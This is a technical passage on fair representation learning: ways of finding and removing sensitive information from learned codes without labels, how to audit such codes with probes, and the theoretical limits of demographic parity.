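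| Features that agree with y | Shape-stable, environment 1 | Shape-stable, environment 2 | Colour-stable, environment 1 | Colour-stable, environment 2 | Pooled data, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Only X₁ (shape) | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Only X₂ (colour) | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

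The two processes have different environments, but the averages over those environments are identical. Any algorithm that receives only the pooled data therefore returns the same answer for both. If it deletes colour, it is right for the shape-stable process and wrong for the colour-stable one. Selecting the most accurate classifier helped when the target was independent of the sensitive factor, but here it favours colour in both cases.

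Lin and colleagues prove that the problem is general. For any pooled distribution with spurious features, another process generates the same distribution but makes some of those features invariant. This result is the counterpart, for data with target labels, of the impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement.

### What happened when colour was the stable feature

To test this, Lin and colleagues used CMNIST, a standard set of coloured digits that follows the shape-stable process, and built MCOLOR, a variant that follows the colour-stable one. The spurious feature agreed with the label in only 10% of test images, so a classifier that relied on it did worse than guessing.

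They compared ordinary training with two methods that need no environment labels. One is Learning from Failure (LfF), from Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*. The other is EIIL, from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which does receive the environment labels, looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. The table shows test accuracy:

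| Method | Environment labels | CMNIST (shape stable) | MCOLOR (colour stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Ordinary training and LfF relied mainly on colour in both datasets, and EIIL relied on shape in both. Only IRM adapted to the dataset. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, since EIIL reached 72.5% on CMNIST and 74.0% on MCOLOR, and LfF reached about 77% on both.

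### Side information that restores a solution

The method that gives *ZIN* its name replaces environment labels with an extra variable Z recorded alongside each example, such as the date or place of a photograph. It works as follows:

1. A small network sorts the examples into a few environments on the basis of Z alone.
2. The main model trains one classifier for all environments, and a separate classifier for each.
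3. The penalty is the amount by which the separate classifiers fit better than the common one. It is zero if the features have the same relation to the target everywhere.
4. The sorting network trains to make the penalty as large as possible, while the main model trains to minimise its prediction error plus λ times the penalty.

Lin and colleagues prove that, given some technical assumptions, this method finds the invariant features if Z meets two conditions. First, Z must add no information about the target once the invariant features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some way of splitting the data by Z so that the feature's relation to the target differs between groups. The method fails if either condition is not met.

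The penalty for using colour can be small. In the shape-stable process, if Z reveals the environment, shape alone has a penalty of zero. Adding colour lowers the prediction error by 0.208 nats and raises the penalty to 0.0085 nats, so the method drops colour only when λ exceeds about 24.

A developer can't produce Z by sorting the training examples by label. Within a group defined by the label, the label is already known, so every feature, even an invariant one, appears to change its relation to the target. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL violates their first condition in this way because it assigns each training example to a group separately.

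*ZIN* also includes an experiment on CelebA, with "Smiling" as the target and sex as the spuriously correlated attribute. Z consisted of up to seven other attribute labels, including "Young", "Eyeglasses", "Blond Hair" and "Chubby". The lowest accuracy across test environments was 47.6% both with ordinary training and with *ZIN* using one attribute. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with all seven. IRM, which had sex labels, reached 75.0%.

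This is progress without sex labels, but the side information was not neutral. Nam and colleagues found that hair colour and gender are highly correlated in CelebA, so the "Blond Hair" label carries some of the information in the missing sex label. Another of the seven attributes, "High Cheekbones", may break the first condition, since smiling raises the cheeks.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar impossibility for graph data, such as molecules. They replace side information with the assumption that the same feature is more strongly related to the target in every environment, and write that this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*. But with the numbers above, colour agrees with y more often than shape does in all four environments, so the assumption holds for both processes and can't distinguish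 them. Their method also needs an assistant model that picks up the changing part of the graph, and the missing knowledge has to be supplied through that model.

### Bias that a network learns first

LfF assumes that a network learns the biased feature earlier and more easily than the target. Nam and colleagues support this with an experiment on digits whose colours nearly always matched the digit. A network trained to recognise the digit got 50.3% on test images without that correlation, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on uncorrelated images. When colour was the target and the digit the bias, the correlation barely affected accuracy (99.97% versus 100%). The network trained to recognise the digit quickly fitted the images that matched the correlation and learned the exceptions later.

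LfF trains two networks at once. The loss of the first exaggerates its early preferences:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label and q lies between 0 and 1. Each example's gradient is p^q times the ordinary one. With q = 0.7, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network gives each image the weight

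weight = CE_first / (CE_first + CE_second)

where CE is each network's ordinary classification loss, −log p. Suppose that most smiling people in a dataset are women. For a smiling man, the first network might assign a probability of 0.2 to the correct label and the second 0.6, which gives a weight of 0.76. For a smiling woman, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 give a weight of 0.19.

On CelebA, with hair colour as the target and gender as the bias, LfF raised accuracy on the images that go against the correlation from 52.5% to 81.2%. Group DRO, which uses gender labels to improve the worst-off group, reached 83.4%. With heavy makeup as the target, LfF raised accuracy less, from 33.8% to 45.5%, while Group DRO reached 50.2%.

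The assumption is plausible when the sensitive attribute shows in large areas of the picture and the target in a few pixels. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of human knowledge, since someone has to judge whether the bias in a dataset fits the pattern. If the target is the easier feature, the first network learns the target, and the second network concentrates on the images the first gets wrong, which are likely to be blurred, unusual or mislabelled. This may have happened in the CelebA test of Lin and colleagues, where LfF's average accuracy at recognising smiles was 53.0%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training.

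### Groups on which a reference model is least consistent

EIIL also starts from an ordinary classifier, but uses it to split the training examples into two groups. It looks for a split where the same classifier score means different things in each group. For example, a score of 0.8 might nearly always go with a smile in one group and rarely in the other. It then treats the groups as environments and trains a new model with IRM or Group DRO.

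Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference classifier relies only on the spurious feature, the most inconsistent sorting puts the examples where that feature agrees with the target in one group and the rest in the other. With a reference classifier based on colour, the 85% of examples in the pooled data of the *ZIN* example where colour agrees with y would form one group, and the other 15% would form the second. Shape agrees with y in 75% of the examples in each group (63.75/85 and 11.25/15), so a model that has to be consistent across the groups drops colour and keeps shape, even if colour is the stable feature. This explains why EIIL got 67.2% on CMNIST and 17.8% on MCOLOR.

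EIIL works well when ordinary training relies on the bias. Creager and colleagues built a version of the Adult income data in which combinations of race and sex predicted income during training, then reversed the correlations in the test data. Ordinary training classified 31.1% of the test cases correctly, while EIIL classified 78.8% correctly without information about which columns were sensitive. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photos pasted onto land or water backgrounds, EIIL raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 60.3% to 78.7%. Group DRO, trained with the true group labels, reached 84.6%.

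In another experiment, the researchers changed the proportion of wrong labels in CMNIST, which determines how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour was the better predictor, the reference classifier learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10%, the reference classifier learned shape, and EIIL failed even though ordinary training did well. A reference classifier programmed to use colour worked at every proportion of wrong labels, but programming it this way requires knowing the bias in advance.

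EIIL aims for group sufficiency, which means that a given score should mean the same thing in every group, rather than for demographic parity. Choosing a method's settings can also involve sensitive labels. In a test on toxic online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the researchers tuned every method by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

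### Rare latent values

*Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) describes a debiasing VAE that learns to detect faces while compressing the images into a latent code. The algorithm shows the network more of the faces whose codes are rare. Because it deletes nothing from the code, nobody has to identify which dimension represents skin colour.

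For each latent dimension i, the algorithm keeps a histogram Q_i of the values in the training faces. It picks a face for the next batch with a probability proportional to

∏_i 1 / ( Q_i(z_i) + α )

A smaller α means stronger correction. Suppose two faces differ in only one dimension, where 30% of faces share the first face's value and 2% share the second's. The algorithm picks the second face 3.3 times as often as the first when α = 0.1, and 10.3 times as often when α = 0.01.

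The researchers trained the detector on 200,000 CelebA faces and as many images without faces. They tested it on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries, labelled by sex and by lighter or darker skin. Accuracy rose from 95.1% without the correction to 97.4% with α = 0.001. The variance of accuracy across the four groups fell from 28.8 to 9.4, so the standard deviation fell from 5.4 points to 3.1. Detection of darker-skinned men improved significantly but never reached the level for lighter-skinned men, because the training data still contained few faces of darker-skinned men.

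The assumption suits face detection, in which every face has the same correct answer and the main problem is a shortage of examples. But the groups that are rare in the data are not always the disadvantaged ones. The ten faces with the highest probabilities showed headwear, glasses, tilted heads and shadows as well as darker skin. About 61% of the people in CelebA's test images are women, so a dimension for sex would lead the algorithm to pick men more often, even for a task with more errors on women. The algorithm can also miss a rare combination of common values, because it keeps a separate histogram for each dimension.

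### Groups that PCA reconstructs unequally

KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, look for the disadvantaged group itself. They assume that it is the group that suffers most when everyone shares one compressed representation. For a group G, with one row of data per person, they define

loss(G) = ‖G − GP‖² − ‖G − Ĝ‖²

GP is the group's reconstruction from principal components fitted to everyone, and Ĝ is its best reconstruction from the same number of components fitted to that group alone. The algorithm draws two small starting groups at random and adds each remaining person to whichever group then has the larger average loss. After that, it moves people one at a time to the other group whenever this increases the difference in average loss between the groups.

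On a sample of 2,000 students with 36 variables each, it found groups of 1,258 and 742 with average losses of 0.06 and 5.46. Fair PCA, a method that evens out the losses of given groups, then lowered the larger loss to 1.48 and raised the smaller one to 1.77, which reduced the difference from 5.40 to 0.29.

The discovered groups are not very stable. Across 30 random starts, the overlap between groups from different runs was mostly between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means identical groups. Two random sets of 1,258 students out of 2,000 would overlap by about 0.46, so if the measure refers to the larger group, the agreement is not far above chance. The method also isn't entirely free of labels, since the researchers replaced each category, such as a course, with its students' graduation rate before the analysis.

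Daytime or evening attendance and the choice of course separated the groups most clearly. Gender ranked among the five most important variables for the disadvantaged group, but it appeared as a leading single-variable rule for that group in only one of the 30 runs. A person still has to judge whether such a group deserves protection or reflects how the data were recorded. In KM and Jain's results, the 1,808 daytime students had a larger average loss than the 192 evening students (2.20 versus 1.06), which is evidence against the idea that rare groups are the disadvantaged ones.

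### Unsupervised features in large models

Recent work uses sparse autoencoders to look for the biased part inside large pretrained models. These networks convert the list of numbers that a model computes internally for an input into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Training needs no concept labels and minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. Beta-VAE instead uses a short code and pushes its entries towards independence, but with both methods researchers hope that each entry will follow one recognisable concept.

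The best results come from the method SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a classifier on the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so profession and gender were indistinguishable from the labels. The researchers identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's predictions, read example texts for each, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They then switched these off. The table shows results on a balanced set of biographies, where agreement with gender should be 50%:

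| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Correct profession, worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels instead | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The demographic parity gap, here the difference between women and men in the rate of "nurse" predictions, fell from about 75 points to 8 without gender labels at any step. This is consistent with *ZIN*, because the people who read the features supplied knowledge the data lacked, that gender should not count. Selecting features by their judgement worked as well overall as selecting them with gender labels, and better for the worst-off group. But the task had two professions and only 67 features to read. *Scalable Circuit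 Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results on the same biographies with a newer way of finding the relevant features, and agreement with gender again stayed near 50%.

In image models, researchers have usually used labels when naming the features. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without any labels for gender, age or race, but they used labelled groups to find the "social neurons". For instance, a feature qualified as female if it was active for at least 90% of the women and fewer than 90% of the men. They then switched off the strongest such feature for each group.

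The next test had CLIP retrieve faces for neutral descriptions and measured Max Skew, which is low when the retrieved images show men and women equally often. Using the autoencoder on the text side reduced Max Skew from 33.5 to 16.2 for occupations and from 21.9 to 7.1 for adjectives. But on a larger version of CLIP, the same approach raised it from 23.2 to 26.9 for activities.

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the usual procedure on CelebA, also with CLIP. They used images labelled male or female to choose features, then removed those features from the reconstruction. Max Skew, here on a scale 100 times smaller, rose from 0.29 without correction to 0.57. Their own method, which also needs the gender labels, combines the chosen features into one direction and removes it from the original representation. This lowered the skew to 0.26. They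 also tried choosing features without labels, by comparing each feature's activity with how well the images matched prompts such as "a photo of a male", but this failed to find the relevant ones.

Feature names can also mislead. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, examined features of Google's Gemma 2 language models on hospital discharge summaries. A public catalogue described one feature as vehicle maintenance and repairs, but in the summaries it was active for heart valve replacements. The researchers used patients' recorded race to find the feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black. It responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

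Switching that feature off helped in a simple task. When the smaller Gemma model wrote invented case histories of cocaine abuse, the share with Black patients fell from 88% to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. The researchers then tried more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from real notes, and switched off seven to nine race-related features at once. This changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by at most 2.9%, and in three of five tasks it did not affect the bias.

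Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be more dispersed in such tasks and entangled with clinical concepts. Removing it would then remove medical information too, and a user would have to determine whether each clinical feature also stands for race.

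## Testing the fair part for leftover sensitive information

Developers can choose the biased part with labels, with a learned mask or by inspecting features one at a time. With any of these methods, they need to test the fair part to find out how much sensitive information remains in it. The test requires the sensitive attribute for a sample of people, even if the encoder was trained without it.

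### How an audit works

Creager and colleagues tested FFVAE, which trains with sensitive labels, using a procedure that suits any encoder:

1. Set aside an audit set of people the encoder never sees in training.
2. Train the encoder on everyone else and freeze it.
3. Encode the audit set and delete the biased part.
4. On some of the audit set, train a probe to predict the sensitive attribute from the remaining code, and a task classifier to predict a target such as smiling.
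5. On the rest of the audit set, measure the probe's accuracy and the task classifier's parity gap.

They also trained a probe to predict the sensitive attribute from the biased part alone. If that probe does no better than guessing, the biased part may not hold the attribute, and deleting that part may have removed little sensitive information.

The first step guards against overfitting. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* that limits on unfairness estimated from the training and validation data can be too low for people outside those data.

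### From probe accuracy to parity gap

A probe that guesses sex is itself a classifier with a parity gap. Suppose it recognises a share a of the women and a share b of the men correctly. It then answers "female" for a of the women and 1 − b of the men. Its balanced accuracy is (a + b)/2, so

gap = a − (1 − b) = 2 · (balanced accuracy) − 1

A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.60 has a demographic parity gap of 0.20. A classifier trained on the same code for another purpose could make the same predictions, and it would then be equally unfair.

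Plain accuracy can't be converted this way. On CelebA, a probe that always predicts "female" is correct about 61% of the time but has a gap of zero.

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) proves the converse, that no classifier trained on the code can have a larger parity gap than the best possible probe. Any classifier with a parity gap can serve as a probe if we read its positive predictions as "female" or, when men receive more of them, as "male", and the best possible probe does at least as well.

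A probe that recovers sensitive information from the fair part proves that this part can be used unfairly. If a probe fails, another might still succeed, because in practice nobody knows the best possible probe.

### A small gap on one task, a large one in the code

The two measurements can differ enormously. Shkabrii and colleagues trained probes to predict sex from FairSplit's Fair Space, the part of the code that its classifier uses. The nonlinear probe was a neural network with two hidden layers. The table compares its results with the parity gap of FairSplit's own classifier for each CelebA target:

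| Target | Balanced accuracy of the nonlinear probe | Parity gap of that probe | Parity gap of the task classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 95.9% | 92 points | 8.5 points |
| Wavy hair | 94.8% | 90 points | 26.6 points |
| Attractive | 94.5% | 89 points | 18.3 points |

The Fair Space therefore gives reasonably balanced predictions of smiling, but it still contains nearly all the information needed to tell men from women. For "Attractive", even a linear probe reached 88.2% on the Fair Space, compared with 85.7% on the entire code of an ordinarily trained network. The bound that Shkabrii and colleagues proved grows with the largest weight in the classifier's last layer, and a probe can use large weights to magnify small differences between groups.

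The better measurement depends on who uses the code. A company that trains every classifier itself can check each one, and a small gap on its actual tasks may be enough. If it gives the code to other companies, it can't check what they build, so the probe is the better guide. When Shkabrii and colleagues replaced FairSplit's linear classifier for "Attractive" with a nonlinear one, the gap rose from 18.3 to 23.1 points. This is still far below the probe's 89, because a classifier trained to predict attractiveness doesn't need to use all the information about sex in the code.

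Recovering the sensitive attribute with a probe doesn't show that a classifier relies on it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compared classifiers trained on biased data with one trained on balanced data. Linear probes recovered the attribute about equally well from all of them, although the classifier trained on balanced data was much more accurate on its worst-performing group.

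### Why a probe at chance proves little

Suppose that two of the remaining dimensions take only the values +1 and −1, each equally often. The two always have the same sign in women's codes and opposite signs in men's. Both dimensions average zero in each group, and logistic regression, the usual linear probe, gives every face a 50% probability of being female. But the product of the two values is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so it identifies each person's sex.

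Even a linear task classifier can be unfair with this code. If it predicts a smile whenever the sum of the two numbers exceeds 1, it predicts one for half of the women and none of the men, a gap of 50 percentage points that the fitted linear probe would have missed.

Results on real data also change with the probe. Shkabrii and colleagues measured these balanced accuracies for the sensitive attribute:

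| Data and code | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary training | 71.7% | 79.1% | 50% |
| Adult, FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% | 50% |
| COMPAS, ordinary training | 45.1% | 48.5% | 25% |
| COMPAS, FairSplit | 25.3% | 35.2% | 25% |

On Adult, FairSplit reduced the largest demonstrated gap from 43 to 21 points when measured with a linear probe, but only from 58 to 57 with a nonlinear probe. On COMPAS, the linear probe did no better than guessing, but the nonlinear probe still detected some sensitive information.

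This makes audits based on linear probes hard to interpret. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that linear probes for the sensitive attribute had an AUC of 0.746 on an ordinary model's code and 0.542 on the fair model's, where guessing scores 0.5. The fair model is clearly better against linear probes, but the figures for Adult show how much such probes can miss. Methods that delete directions from a code have the same weakness, and *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) notes that they give a guarantee only against linear attackers.

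A neural network is a better probe, but it can still miss sensitive information that other probes find. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used three kinds of probe to test codes from which its method had removed a sensitive concept. On the dataset Dial-Mention, where always choosing the larger group is right 50.1% of the time, a four-layer neural network reached 52.9% accuracy. A support vector machine reached 56.0%, and a nearest-neighbour probe, which gives each code the label of the most similar codes, reached 57.3%. With two groups of equal size, these accuracies correspond to gaps of about 6, 12 and 15 points.

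A method trained against an adversary is particularly likely to pass a weak test, because its encoder has learned to defeat one specific adversary. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) cites six earlier studies in which stronger adversaries recovered sensitive attributes from codes that adversarial training had supposedly made fair.

### Mean codes and sampled codes

Auditors of a VAE should also test the version of the code that people will use, which is normally the mean code. In Locatello and colleagues' 2019 benchmark, stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of sampled codes but raised that of mean codes, except with DIP-VAE-I. The average mutual information between dimensions mostly followed the same pattern.

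A probe can recover much more sensitive information from the mean code than from the sampled code. Suppose that one remaining dimension has a mean of 0.3 for every woman and −0.3 for every man, and that the encoder adds noise with variance 0.91, so the sampled code has a total variance of 1. A probe on the sampled code can reach a balanced accuracy of at most 62%, which means a gap of 25 points between the shares of women and men it labels as women. A probe on the mean code can identify everyone's sex from the same dimension.

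Creager and colleagues encountered this problem on CelebA, where mean codes gave much larger parity gaps than sampled ones. Using one fixed sample per photograph led to overfitting, so they drew a new one for each photograph in every training batch.

Sampling protects the attribute only if nobody can remove the noise. In the example above, someone who has the encoder can average 25 samples for the same photograph, which raises the probe's accuracy to 94%. They can also read the mean directly from the encoder's output. An organisation that wants the protection of sampling has to keep the encoder private and release only one sample per person. A company that releases the encoder should audit the mean code, even if its own classifiers use sampled codes.

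Large language models involve a similar choice, because there are several ways to extract a vector from them. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) tested whether vectors computed from health records reveal a patient's recorded race. The researchers trained a linear probe on 20,000 examples balanced across five groups, so guessing would score 20%. They also used a small neural network as a second probe. They then probed other vectors from the same model, such as the average over all words, to see whether their method for reducing the leak had worked on all of them or only on the vector it targeted.

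### Disentanglement scores as a substitute

Disentanglement scores are an unreliable test for leftover sensitive information because they can be high or low for reasons unrelated to the sensitive attribute. Locatello and colleagues found that most of them tracked fairness on images with independent factors. When two factors were correlated, however, Träuble and colleagues found that common scores were of limited use for revealing their entanglement, which they partly attribute to averaging over many factors.

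The link is weaker still for tables. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, trained 75 models, with five kinds of VAE, five datasets and three seeds each. Four of the datasets were tables and the fifth was dSprites. They trained a logistic regression on each code and correlated its parity gap with several properties of the model:

| Property | Correlation with the parity gap |
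|---|---|
| Causal effect strength | 0.377 |
| Specificity of the effects | 0.302 |
| MIG | −0.053 |
| Modularity | −0.063 |
| Feature-group disentanglement, a version of DCI for tables | −0.096 |

Causal effect strength (CES) measures how much the decoder's output changes when one latent dimension moves up to three standard deviations from its mean. Models with stronger effects had larger parity gaps, while the three scores related to disentanglement were almost unrelated to the gap.

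CES is not a practical fairness test either. Its correlation of 0.377 with the gaps accounts for only about 14% of their variance. CES also had a strong correlation of −0.886 with reconstruction error. On the Adult data, beta-VAE had a CES of almost zero and about twice the ordinary VAE's reconstruction error. CES may therefore be linked to unfairness simply because codes with more information about people also contain more about their groups.

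The weak results for the other scores also have limits. Average MIG was at most 0.15 for every kind of VAE, so the study cannot show whether a well-disentangled code of tabular data would be fairer. Two of the five datasets, dSprites and Wine Quality, don't describe people, and pooling the datasets mixes differences between models with differences between datasets. Roy and colleagues call their parity gap an exploratory proxy.

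### Large re-evaluations

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of fair representations. They compared eight methods on six tabular datasets: COMPAS, Adult, a bank's marketing data, German credit records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. For each method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times, searched through 100 settings for each split, and then trained the method at 11 strengths of its fairness penalty. They fitted about 225,000 models in all.

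The audit used AutoML, software that automatically tries many kinds of classifier and their settings, to predict the sensitive attribute from each code. This took another 110,000 fits.

The eight methods did about equally well when judged by the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in their predictions. The probes separated them into two groups:

| Type of code | Methods | What AutoML could predict |
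|---|---|---|
| With random noise or coarse rounding | BinaryMI, DetBinaryMI, VFAE, ICVAE | Close to guessing at strong penalties |
| Deterministic, without coarse rounding | DebiasClassifier, NVP, LFR, DeepDomainConfusion | Well above guessing at many or all penalty strengths |

VFAE and ICVAE are variational autoencoders, so this result fits the difference between sampled and mean codes. DebiasClassifier, which trains against an adversary, made fair predictions on COMPAS at strong penalties, but ethnicity could still be predicted from its code. Cerrato and colleagues explain that when the target is correlated with the sensitive attribute, a weak classifier also tends to be fairly balanced across groups. A small parity gap may therefore result from poor predictions rather than from a code free of sensitive information.

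They also argue theoretically that if every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, no layer can lose information, so the code contains as much about the sensitive attribute as the original data. Rounding or adding noise breaks this condition.

The theorem is easy to overstate because an activation function that keeps different values apart doesn't by itself prevent information loss. The weights before it can still merge different inputs, and deleting the biased part also merges them. Cerrato and colleagues add that information can remain in a code but become harder for a classifier to extract. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the theorem, although it used tabular data, not face images.

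Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, trained more than 400 models with five fairness methods on three face datasets and tested how well attackers could recover sensitive information from them. One task was to classify whether people in CelebA photos were smiling, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Existing attacks recovered gender less accurately from the fair models than from the biased ones, whether the attacker had the model's internal features or only its predictions.

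An attacker who could compare the fair model's predictions with those of the original biased model inferred the sensitive attribute more accurately than one who saw only the fair model's. For example, suppose the old model gave a woman a smiling score of 0.9 and a man 0.5, and the new model gives both 0.7. Her score fell and his rose, and that difference reveals which person is which. A company that replaces an unfair classifier while the old one is still available may therefore expose the attribute it was trying to hide.

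### Audits with a margin of error

A finite audit set adds uncertainty even when the probe is good. Suppose a probe answers "female" for 52% of 500 women and 48% of 500 men. The measured gap is 4 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10, so the audit can't rule out a 10-point gap even for this one probe.

Luo and colleagues build this uncertainty into their method, FRG. The user chooses the largest acceptable parity gap and a confidence level. FRG trains an encoder and an adversary on one part of the data, then computes a confidence interval for the adversary's parity gap on the rest. It returns the encoder only if the whole interval lies within the limit, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

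Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six existing methods on three datasets, each with two or three tasks. The other methods either broke the chosen limit with a probability of at least 10% or predicted less accurately. FRG's guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, but they use a trained network that only approximates it. The confidence interval accounts for the limited number of people, but not for information that the adversary failed to find.

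The result also applies only to people like those in the audit set. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) argues that nobody can guarantee a representation's fairness without access to the data distribution at the time of use. That distribution may differ between universities, programs and academic years.

### What an adequate audit report includes

- The number of people in each group, where their sensitive labels came from, and confirmation that neither the encoder nor the probe trained on the people used for the final measurement.
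- The balanced accuracy of several kinds of probe, including nonlinear ones, with the level for guessing, the parity gap of the strongest probe and a confidence interval.
- The same probes' results on the full code and on the biased part alone.
- Whether the probes used mean or sampled codes, and which of these, or the encoder itself, other people will receive.
- The accuracy and parity gap of task classifiers for several targets, next to the difference in base rates.
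- The population and period the data come from, and when to repeat the audit.

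## What a clean split cannot guarantee

If the fair part of a code is independent of sex, then any classifier built on it satisfies demographic parity, as Creager and colleagues argued. This holds whatever the target, even if the user wants to discriminate. But the classifier may still be inaccurate, make different errors for each sex, or lose parity when the population changes.

### The cost of unequal base rates

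Take a collection of photographs in which 60% of the women and 40% of the men are smiling. A perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 20 points, so a classifier that satisfies parity must make mistakes. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how many:

1. Under parity, the classifier predicts a smile for the same share r of women and of men.
2. Each mistake changes the number of predicted smiles by one. The classifier must therefore be wrong about at least |0.6 − r| of the women and at least |r − 0.4| of the men.
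3. Whatever r is, these two distances add up to at least 0.2.

Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. For CelebA's "Attractive" label, the base rates of women and men differ by 40 points, so parity means an error rate of at least 20% for at least one of them. This limit applies to any encoder, even one that overcomes the difficulty Träuble and colleagues proved for fitting correlated factors.

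The overall error rate can be low even when the error rate for one group is high. With r = 0.6, the classifier could be right about every woman and wrong about 20% of the men. If men make up a tenth of the people, the overall error rate is only 2%.

Approximate parity allows lower error, because the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the base-rate difference minus the parity gap. In the journal version, Zhao and Gordon (2022) show that the bound for exact parity is tight. Given the best possible classifier for each group, they construct a randomised classifier that satisfies parity with the fewest possible errors.

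Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. An adversary tried to recover sex from the code, and they varied its weight in the loss:

| Weight of the adversary | Parity gap (points) | Sum of the two error rates (points) | Difference between the error rates (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
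| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 11.2 |

Most of the parity gap disappeared while error rose by two points. Even without an adversary, the network made many more errors than the bound requires, so the bound did not require the increase. A tight bound matters most when the target is easy to predict, as smiling is. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 made the predictions much worse and hardly improved parity.

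On the Adult dataset, the difference between the two groups' error rates barely changed. Zhao and Gordon prove that fair codes bring these rates together if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups. They attribute the remaining difference to label noise and to differences between the groups' best rules.

### Equal predictions, unequal errors

Parity can also conflict with other fairness criteria. Suppose the fair part has one dimension, which equals 1 for a predicted smile and 0 otherwise. To make it independent of sex, the encoder records a randomly chosen sixth of the smiling women as not smiling, and a sixth of the non-smiling men as smiling. The results for 100 women and 100 men are as follows:

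| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actually smiling | 60 | 40 |
| Predicted to smile | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong predictions | 10 | 10 |
| Smiling people recognised | 83% | 100% |
| Non-smiling people predicted to smile | 0% | 17% |
| Predicted smiles that are correct | 100% | 80% |

The code is independent of sex and 90% of the predictions are correct, but the errors differ between women and men. If the same error rates applied to loan decisions instead of smile detection, 17% of creditworthy women would be turned down, while no creditworthy men would be.

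Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, point out that a perfectly fair code can allow the largest possible gaps in error rates, because a classifier may still exploit the sensitive attribute among people with the same outcome. For example, suppose half of each sex is smiling, and a code equals 1 for smiling women and non-smiling men and 0 for everyone else. The code equals 1 for half of each sex, so it does not reveal anyone's sex. But a classifier that predicts a smile whenever the code is 1 is right about every woman and wrong about every man.

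This code is also useless for predicting smiles across the whole population, and Shen and colleagues base their answer on that fact. They define α as the largest parity gap that any classifier can reach on the code, and β as twice the amount by which the best classifier for the target falls short of perfect balanced accuracy. They prove that seven measures of unfairness, including gaps in error rates and in calibration, are all at most a constant times the larger of α and β, where the constant depends on the group sizes and base rates.

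The guarantee covers only targets that the code predicts well. Shen and colleagues consider this acceptable because they think people are unlikely to use inaccurate predictions, which seems optimistic. If base rates differ, α and β can't both be zero.

### Independence overall and within each outcome

Requiring more independence would not solve the problem shown in the table above. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when the base rate of smiling differs between the sexes, a code that is independent of sex in the whole population, and also among smiling people and among non-smiling people, carries no information about whether someone is smiling.

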